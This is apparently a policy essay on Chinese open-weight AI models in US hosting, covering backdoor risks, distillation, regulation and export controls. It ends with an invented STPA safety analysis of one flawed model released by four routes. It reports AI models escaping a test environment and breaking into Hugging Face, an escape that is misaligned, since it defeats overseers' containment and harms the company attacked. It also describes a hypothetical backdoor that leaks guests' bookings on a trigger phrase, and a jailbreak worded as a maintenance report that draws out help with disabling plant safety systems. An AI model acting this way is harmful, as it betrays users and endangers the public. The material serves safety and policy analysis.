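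AWS has the ordinary powers of a host, but it can't tell from the weights which texts DeepSeek trained the model on, which answers DeepSeek rewarded, or whether somebody deliberately trained a fault into it.

A hostile developer could, for example, train a model to reveal other guests' bookings whenever a message contained a certain odd phrase. AWS could send it ten thousand ordinary messages and find nothing wrong. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The Defense Department had a similar worry about Claude, but it could question Anthropic in an American court.

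The worry is reasonable but very hard to settle, because a sound model and a model with a well-hidden fault would both pass the test. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recalls similar fears about network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. That is weak evidence about AI models, which are much harder to inspect than routers. The hotel chain can do more to protect itself by limiting what the assistant can reach. If the assistant can look up only the booking of the guest who is writing, an attacker gains nothing by using the odd phrase.

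AWS also can't tell how much of a model's ability came from another developer's model. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, in which they accused six Chinese developers of training on answers extracted from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The six include all five Chinese developers on AWS's list. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

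How much the copying helped is less certain. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ball had little reason to play down distillation's effect, since the Chinese developers allegedly copied OpenAI's models, among others.

### What the Chinese government can do

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

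China's 2023 regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer that only uploads weights for foreigners to download seems to fall largely outside it. The regulation also commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", which could justify either allowing or restricting open weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping similarly called for openness and open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable and guarding against loss of control. Some observers took the line about openness as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and security.

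Open release has served China well so far. It puts Chinese technology into foreign companies' work and attracts investors and staff to Chinese startups. It also helps developers that are short of chips, because other people supply the machines that run the models. The House committees quote a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

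Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy. The strongest models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone using one to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to go through platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely reason to end it. Webster offers these judgements as hypotheses, based on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

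Uren and Sharma both mention reports that the government is considering export controls on its developers' most advanced weights, but no such control appears to be in force. As far as anyone has reported, Z.AI itself chose to delay publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

The Chinese government has almost complete power over the next release. If it stopped exporting new weights, the hotel chain's assistant would keep working as before, because the government has almost no power over the copies that foreigners already have.

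### US measures in force and under discussion

Much of what people describe as US action against Chinese models is still only a proposal or a press report.

| Measure | Status by early December 2026 | Who has to act, or would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Enacted in December 2025 | The Defense Department |
| Entity List designation of Zhipu (Z.AI) | In force | Companies that export to Zhipu |
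| Checks on who uses advanced chips in overseas data centres | In force since November 2026 | The data centres |
| Entity List designation of DeepSeek | A panel approved it, but the administration held off in June | Companies that export to DeepSeek |
| Entity List designation of, or sanctions on, Moonshot | Officials threatened both in July | Exporters, banks and other business partners |
| Liability for US companies that host Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration | Inference hosts |
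| Compulsory disclosure of the use of Chinese AI | Reportedly under discussion | Companies that use the models |
| Wider ban on Chinese models in the Defense Department | Senate proposal | The department and its suppliers |
| Ban on Chinese models throughout the federal government | Bill introduced on 1 October | Agencies and their software suppliers |

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence. Zhipu is already on it, yet it published GLM-5.3 in August, and AWS offers its Z.AI models. The listing restricts American exports to Zhipu, and a customer who downloads Zhipu's weights isn't exporting anything.

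Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, attributes the delay in blacklisting DeepSeek to the administration's wish to avoid friction with China. In July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Uren thought at the time that some designations seemed certain. But according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the administration had not designated anyone over distillation by mid-October, and Chinese open-weight models were still broadly legal on the commercial market.

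Sanctions could do more than the Entity List, depending on the model's licence. Sharma notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions barred American companies from dealing with Moonshot, a large American host probably couldn't make that agreement, and so couldn't lawfully offer the model. A host can use a permissively licensed model without contacting the developer, so the effect of sanctions on such models would be less obvious.

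Government purchasing rules are the most developed measures. The House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would require agencies to remove covered Chinese AI from their systems, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It also covers software built on Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, among the American companies using such models. Under the bill, Anysphere might have to replace a model before it could sell a product to a federal agency.

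The Senate's proposal for the Defense Department names ten Chinese developers and extends to models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Without that extension, a supplier could slightly modify Qwen and sell it under a new name. But the department would have to recognise the derivative, and the House committees point out that people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Fingerprints might help if the developers had prepared them before release and cooperated with the department.

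The government doesn't know who uses these models, and disclosure would address that. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs, but it has paid the developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of such use. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a disclosure requirement for companies like Airbnb and DoorDash. The requirement would cost much less than a ban, and if the government later found a serious fault in one model, it would know whom to warn.

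The government can also test foreign models without anyone's permission once the weights are public. US and UK institutes have tested Kimi K3, and the US standards agency NIST rated Zhipu's latest model the most capable open-weight model so far in cyber operations. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Many people would have the weights by then, so the assessment couldn't stop the model from spreading, but AWS and the hotel chain could read it before adopting the model.

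### Which chokepoints work

Export controls normally stop something from leaving a country, so they are poorly suited to a file that anyone can download from China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still help after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places where a few identifiable parties handle something that everyone else needs.

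Governments cannot easily restrict access to a model once its weights are published. The June order to Anthropic worked because Anthropic and its cloud partners ran every copy of Claude Fable 5, but the Commerce Department could not send a letter to everyone with a copy of Kimi K3. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of some closed models' weights. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

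Computing power is a better candidate, because training a strong model takes many advanced chips and few companies make or operate them. The United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in other countries. The November rule is meant to close this gap (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion.

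This control can affect only future models. It might delay or weaken DeepSeek's next model, but it can't change the one on Bedrock. Its effect on the next model may be small. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive models and that developers can make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods.

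American developers control another chokepoint, since anyone who wants to distil Claude has to send it requests. Zhou describes measures that Anthropic announced in October, including stricter limits on what users can do with the model's reasoning, a detection system with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and charges for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic said these measures had reduced extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99% and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. It also wants other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, because copiers will otherwise move to whichever service is easiest to copy.

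Large inference hosts are a chokepoint for ordinary business customers, who mostly don't want to run a huge model themselves, but a much weaker one for skilled attackers, who can rent or buy machines to run one.

### Whether the government can license weights

A government could try to control publication directly by requiring a licence to share the weights of a powerful model. In the United States, this raises a constitutional problem. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

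US courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, which included posting the code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. It is harder to argue that model weights are speech, because nobody can read a trillion numbers the way programmers read each other's code to learn how it works.

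The First Amendment problem remains even though DeepSeek is in China, because Americans also have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing for mail the government had classed as foreign communist propaganda. A researcher in Ohio who wanted to download a Chinese model could try a similar argument.

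The government has a stronger case for restricting a product that sends data to China. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok to cut ties with its Chinese owner or stop operating in the United States, relying on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. This reasoning would support restrictions on DeepSeek's app much better than restrictions on the weights, since the copy on Bedrock sends no data to DeepSeek.

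Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and observes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. When an agency refuses to buy a model, everyone else can still publish and use it. If Congress created a licence, the kind of protections Vagle wants would probably include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick access to a court. The June order to Anthropic would be a bad template for such a system.

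### Chinese developers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If the hotel chain opened a hotel in Lisbon and used the same assistant there, DeepSeek would normally be the provider of the model, because it developed the model and made it available in the EU. Running an unmodified copy wouldn't normally make AWS the provider.

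A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before putting the model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has written the required documentation, keeps a copy for the authorities, and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU but has no power over the model.

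The Act exempts open-source models from this duty unless they are classed as posing systemic risk, as the strongest Chinese models may well be. A developer with a European business, such as Alibaba, has good reason to comply, but one with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore a fine. The Commission could do little about the copies already downloaded.

A developer can also prohibit the distribution and use of its model in the EU. If it does so clearly, then under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that builds the model into a system and puts that system on the EU market becomes the model's provider. Suppose DeepSeek's licence excluded the EU, but a Portuguese software company still sold hotels an assistant based on the model. The Portuguese company would then have a model provider's duties, including summarising training data it had never seen.

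The rule ensures that someone is responsible for any model on the market. But the Portuguese company can't perform some of these duties, so the rule works mainly as a warning not to use the model. A careful company will heed the warning, but a careless one can download the weights as easily in Lisbon as in Ohio. Llama 4's licence includes an exclusion of this kind.

European authorities can act more directly on the developer's own service. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order concerned the data DeepSeek collected, and people could still download the company's model weights.

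### The case for restriction

Besides hidden faults, the House committees' case rests on misuse and dependence.

The committees report that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyber exploits by itself, at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

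This is good evidence that open-weight models have become dangerous, but much weaker evidence for restricting American hosts, because the attacker could have used a private copy. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would be equally useful to an attacker, so the danger isn't specific to China.

The argument about dependence better supports a rule on business use. Small American telecom companies bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished. The committees fear that the same could happen with Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months.

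A model differs from a router, though, because the customer has a complete copy that the supplier can't withdraw. According to Sharma, the customer depends on the supplier for the next release. If the hotel chain trains its staff on DeepSeek's models and builds its software around them, it will want DeepSeek's improvements, and DeepSeek or the Chinese government can set the terms. Moonshot has already begun to set terms with Kimi K3's clause for large hosts. Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, since a customer can still retrain on an American model within months. Half a year's work for one model at DoorDash is inconvenient, but far less work than replacing a telephone network.

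### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a group of American companies released a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft and Meta signed it, along with more than 230 others, according to Sharma. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the letter urged the United States to build its own "strong, open ecosystem" and avoid restrictions that would stifle competition or drive innovation abroad.

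Some signatories had a commercial interest in this. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Meta publishes models itself. The companies that lobby for restrictions have interests too. Uren cites a source close to the administration who said that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies ask it to ban open-weight models.

An incident that same month gives the letter's position some independent support. OpenAI models whose safeguards had been turned off for a test escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards interfered, because the analysis involved real attack commands and the developers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events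 in hours rather than the days the company would have expected, and no sensitive data left its systems.

An American open-weight model of similar quality would have done just as well. The letter's signatories and the House committees largely agree on this point, since the committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Reflection AI, a US startup, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October, with 501 billion weights. Raschka estimated in December that Amazon's open-weight Ergo was still 84 days behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American developers closed that gap, companies like Airbnb would have much less reason to use Chinese models, and a restriction would harm them less.

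### Where users would go after a ban on hosting

If the administration made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and AWS removed all of them from Bedrock, the effects would probably depend on what each kind of user wants. No one seems to have measured how users respond to such a change.

The hotel chain would probably switch to an American model. It wants a cheap assistant that works, its lawyers would notice the change in the law, and it has no staff to run a large model itself. For customers like this, a ban would reduce dependence on China at a moderate cost. The chain would be no harder to oversee than before, since AWS would run the new model too.

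Airbnb already runs Qwen without a service like Bedrock, so the rule's effect on Airbnb would depend on whether a company that serves a model only to its own customers counted as a host. If it didn't, other large companies might also start running models themselves. They could still monitor their own use, but no outside host could notice abuse or replace a faulty model for many customers at once.

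Customers outside the United States might move to a Chinese service. Sharma describes Qwen as a way of drawing customers to Alibaba's own cloud. If a Malaysian bank could no longer use Qwen through AWS, it could turn to Alibaba Cloud, where a Chinese company would run the model and receive the messages. A rule meant to reduce Chinese influence would then increase it, and AWS could no longer detect misuse by the bank.

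A US ban would affect attackers the least. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that people share published weights worldwide within minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. He slightly overstates this, because a ban would also stop careless criminals who use whatever service is easiest, but those are the people AWS has the best chance of catching while they remain on Bedrock.

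The essay in which Peng's remark appears still favours banning models that fail a safety review, because a review with no consequences achieves little. Such a ban would at least depend on what a model can do. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would likewise require safety tests for every model, wherever its developer is based. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department set testing practices for cloud companies that host models from developers they have no reason to trust. AWS could then keep serving DeepSeek's model, but would have to test it for dangerous abilities and known faults and monitor how customers used it.

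Such a rule would still miss a well-hidden fault, apply only to hosts within reach of US law, and add costs that large hosts could bear more easily than small ones. But it would leave most business users with a host that can see misuse and act on it. A ban would send some of them to places where nobody outside their own company can see misuse or act on it.

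## The control structure after release, worked through one example

A host can correct a faulty model for all its customers once it learns of the fault. How a warning travels and which copies it reaches depend on how the developer released the model. The example below follows one flaw through four release routes. The case and its numbers are invented.

A company called Alder releases a new model after months of testing. Thirty days later, somebody notices that the model will explain how to disable the alarms and shut-off valves at a chemical plant if the user lays out the request like a maintenance report. Alder had tested for this kind of dangerous help, but only with plain questions, which the model refused.

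### Losses, hazards and constraints

An STPA starts with the losses to prevent. The main one here is that people die or suffer injuries in an attack on a plant. People could also come to harm because they lose the model at a bad moment, so the case has two hazards:

- H-1: A copy of the model gives usable help with disabling a plant's safety systems.
- H-2: People lose the model, or a useful part of it, while they need it for urgent work.

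Leveson and Thomas turn a hazard into a constraint by inverting it. Here the constraint is that no copy may give this help, and Alder's model has already broken it by day 30. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for what must happen once a hazard exists. Here, if a copy gives the dangerous help, somebody must detect it and stop that copy before anyone can use the instructions. This second constraint applies to every copy, so correcting most of them doesn't satisfy it.

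### The same flaw on four routes

Each row of the table is a separate version of the case, in which Alder released the model only by the route in that row. The delays are counted from the discovery on day 30.

| Route | Who learns first | Who can act, and on which copies | Delay | Who confirms that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed fine-tuning | Alder, from its logs | Alder, on the original and all 300 derivatives | Filter the same day | Alder |
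| Cloud partner | The partner, from its logs | The partner, on every copy it runs | Filter after 7 days | The partner, which reports to Alder |
| Isolated network | Alder, from further testing | The ministry that installed the model, on its own copy | Warning after 1 day, corrected version after 56 | The ministry |
| Public weights | A researcher, who posts the finding online | Twelve hosts and an unknown number of other owners, each on their own copies | 20 days for seven hosts, 60 for three more, never for the other two | Each owner for its own copies, and nobody for all of them |

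Alder can act within hours when it runs the service, but somebody at the company still has to give the order. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) described a generic AI company using developers' published safety frameworks and other public sources. In those sources, they found someone who could allow a model to be used inside the company before a full audit, but nobody with the corresponding authority to reduce that use. Real companies may have assigned this authority internally. If Alder hasn't, its filter could take days instead of hours.

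The cloud partner loses most of its seven days because its reviewer misreads the problem. The reviewer sees the strange requests on day 30, takes them for one customer's misuse, and suspends the account, not knowing that the model should have refused them. The partner contacts Alder only when a second customer's account shows the same pattern.

Nobody at the ministry has used the dangerous wording, so the ministry's logs contain no sign of the flaw. Alder delivers a corrected version after two weeks, and the ministry tests it for six more. Carlucci and colleagues worry about much shorter delays, such as the 30-minute delay in OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. The ministry's testing takes about 2,000 times as long. It protects the ministry from a faulty or malicious update, but it also keeps the flawed version in service unless the ministry restricts its use in the meantime.

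When the weights are public, Alder reads the researcher's post at the same time as anyone who might want to exploit what it describes. Alder has corrected weights ready after two weeks, and the remaining delay depends on other people.

### How the lower levels change

When Alder runs the model itself, the control structure is a short ladder. A regulator can give Alder an order, Alder's managers instruct the abuse team, and the team acts on the model. Logs go up to the team, and reports go from the team to the managers and the regulator. After Alder publishes the weights, the lower part looks like this:

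| Link | Control actions going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator to Alder | Order to withdraw the model | Alder's reports |
| Alder to the distribution platform | Request to delete the old file | A reply and download counts |
| Alder to the hosts | Warning and corrected weights, which they may ignore | Whatever they choose to report |
| Host to its own copies | Filter, replace or shut down the model, suspend customers | Logs |
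| Deployer to its own copy | Limit permissions, replace or shut down the model | Logs, if it keeps them |
| Anyone to an attacker's private copy | None | None |

Alder is still near the top of the control structure, but its control line now ends at other organisations instead of the model. Having twelve hosts doesn't make the flawed model easier to stop, because each host can stop only its own copies. If eleven act promptly and the twelfth doesn't, the model is still being served. In the systems Leveson and Thomas describe, by contrast, several operators can each abort a shared operation, so one alert person is enough.

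In this analysis, the private copy in the last row has no controller. An attacker can stop it at any time and sees everything it produces, but doesn't share the goal of keeping people safe. Leveson and Thomas allow for processes with "zero or more controllers", though they warn that a physical process without any often indicates a mistake in the diagram, which is not the case here.

Drawing a control structure can still be useful when nobody can complete it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the exercise may show designers that a planned system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. Alder could have filled in the last row before release and learned that no later correction could protect against private copies, so the model had to be safe enough without one.

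### Seven unsafe control actions

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | UCA-1: The cloud partner does not filter the requests while the model is answering them | H-1 |
| Not taken | UCA-2: A host does not replace the flawed weights while its customers can still get the dangerous answers | H-1 |
| Taken where it does harm | UCA-3: Alder publishes the exact wording that triggers the flaw while most hosts still run the old weights | H-1 |
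| Taken where it does harm | UCA-4: The ministry shuts the model down while its staff are using it to deal with a chemical leak | H-2 |
| Wrong time | UCA-5: The ministry installs the corrected version too late, after a member of staff has obtained the instructions | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | UCA-6: Alder removes its filter while customers' derivatives still have the flaw | H-1 |
| Applied too long | UCA-7: The cloud partner goes on blocking maintenance reports after correcting the model, while engineers need help with real faults | H-2 |

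Leveson and Thomas would keep all seven entries even though a chemical plant may have guards and mechanical locks that would stop the attacker anyway, because a safeguard may fail when it is needed.

UCA-3 is hard to avoid because the exact wording the hosts need to write a filter is also what an attacker needs to use the flaw. Alder could send the wording privately to all twelve hosts only if it knew who they were, and in this invented case the researcher has already made it public.

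### Two failures traced to their causes

In UCA-2, the host took the weights from a distribution platform and has never dealt with Alder. Alder puts a warning about the flaw on its own website, where the host has no particular reason to look. The host could replace its copy within a day but doesn't know that it should, and Alder can't replace the copy itself.

The host also has logs that contain the dangerous answers, but its filter looks for violent or abusive language, and a maintenance report contains neither. The host therefore still trusts Alder's original test results, which were honestly reported but wrong. A list of security contacts, perhaps kept by the distribution platform, would help the warning reach the host. A better filter might let the host find the flaw without a warning.

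Neither would help if the host had read the warning and decided that testing new weights cost too much. The host would already have the knowledge and the means to act, but would need a stronger reason to do so, such as a legal duty or the threat of losing a large customer.

UCA-6 occurs on the route where Alder has the most control. Alder filters the dangerous requests on day 30 and retrains the original model over the next two weeks. Its rule is to remove a temporary filter once the model passes the tests, so when the retrained model passes, Alder removes the filter from the whole service. But the customers who own 80 of the 300 derivatives haven't yet repeated their fine-tuning on the retrained model, and those derivatives start giving dangerous answers again.

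Leveson and Thomas describe a common error of this sort, in which a controller assumes an earlier action succeeded because no feedback contradicts it. Alder tested one model and drew a conclusion about 301. It could easily have avoided this by testing each derivative before removing its filter. Alder can restore the filter on its own service in minutes, but it could not have repaired the mistake if the weights had been public.

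### When a regulator's order stops at the developer

Suppose a regulator orders Alder to withdraw the model. Where Alder runs the model itself, the order takes effect within hours. The cloud partner can also shut it down quickly if Alder passes the order on. Alder can only ask the ministry to stop using its copy, and the ministry may be outside the regulator's authority.

If the weights are public, Alder can obey the order completely without ending use of the model. It deletes the files from its own pages, closes its own service and reports that it has done so. The report is true, but the regulator might conclude from it that the model is no longer in use. All the regulator's information comes from Alder, which doesn't run the hosts' copies and can't see them.

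The regulator would need direct lines to the platform and to the hosts, with a separate legal power behind each line. It could easily get feedback from hosts that sell to the public by opening an account, sending a maintenance report and reading the answer. But if only eight of the twelve hosts were in its country, an order to shut the model down would leave four running, and some customers would move to them or to their own machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to less visible places. In Alder's case, a shutdown order would move users away from hosts whose logs the regulator can reach. Ordering the eight hosts to install the corrected weights would deal with the flaw on their machines without giving honest customers a reason to leave.

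The regulator may also hear about the flaw late. California requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, as Carlucci and colleagues note. On day 30 nobody has attacked a plant, so Alder may not yet have an incident it must report.

### What published analyses include below the developer

Most published uses of STPA on AI stop before a model leaves its developer. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studies an AI agent that might send a company's secret code to outsiders, and treats the company as the system and the internet as outside it. Carlucci and colleagues also draw the boundary around the developer. Their diagram has three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and a coding agent), with the company's code at the bottom. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines the parts of a single tool,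 including the software that checks the model's answers and an engineer on call.

Rismani and colleagues extend their analysis further towards the user. They drew nine diagrams, three for each of their systems, and the image-generator case includes an artist who makes a storyboard and decides whether to publish it. De Troya and colleagues instead started with the city that uses the welfare tool, and did not involve the contractor that developed it.

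None of these studies appears to follow weights from a developer through hosts and modifiers to private copies, although the method doesn't rule this out. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists government regulation as a possible controller, and Mylius suggests extending the analysis to regulators, centres that collect incident reports and computing providers. But Barrett and colleagues analyse a single loop between a human controller and a system containing AI. They leave cases "where no single controller exists" for later work, and published weights are one of those cases.

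### Where the analyst draws the boundary

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts of a system over which its designers have some control. This is sensible for an aircraft, but for a published model it would, oddly, seem to exclude the copies once Alder gives up control of them.

If the boundary includes only Alder, the public-weights version looks fairly good by day 44. The company has corrected its own copy, removed the old file and warned everyone it could, and no control is obviously missing. If the boundary includes every copy, all twelve hosts are still serving the flawed model then, two of them will never replace it, and private copies have no controller. The facts are the same in both analyses, so a reader who sees only the first could be far too confident.

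A boundary can also be too wide. Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone could control a particular hazard, so they chose making and publishing one image as the boundary instead. An analyst of open weights could similarly draw separate control structures for the developer, a typical host and a typical deployer, then list the copies that belong to none of them. That list would probably be the most useful part of the analysis and also the easiest to omit.

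### What the method cannot estimate

STPA considers the worst case and gives no probabilities, so the seven entries in the table look equally important, although a host that ignores a warning is presumably much more common than a chemical leak during a shutdown. STPA also can't determine which entry matters more when two conflict in a particular case. For example, the ministry must stop a dangerous copy but must not shut down one that its staff urgently need.

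Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because the necessary data from inside AI companies isn't public. Mylius defends a qualitative method by arguing that the worst AI accidents have no precedent from which to calculate. That is reasonable for a catastrophe, but researchers could measure some of the quantities in Alder's case, such as how many hosts replace flawed weights and how long they take.

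Even good counts could mislead, because attackers have the most reason to choose a private copy or one of the two hosts that never install the correction.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different structures from the same sources, and Barrett and colleagues know of no technique that guarantees finding every hazard. Another analyst might add an eighth entry to Alder's table, perhaps for a modifier who merges the flawed model into another model.

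The analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google could fix those defects itself, but an analysis of published weights will also reveal gaps that the developer cannot close.
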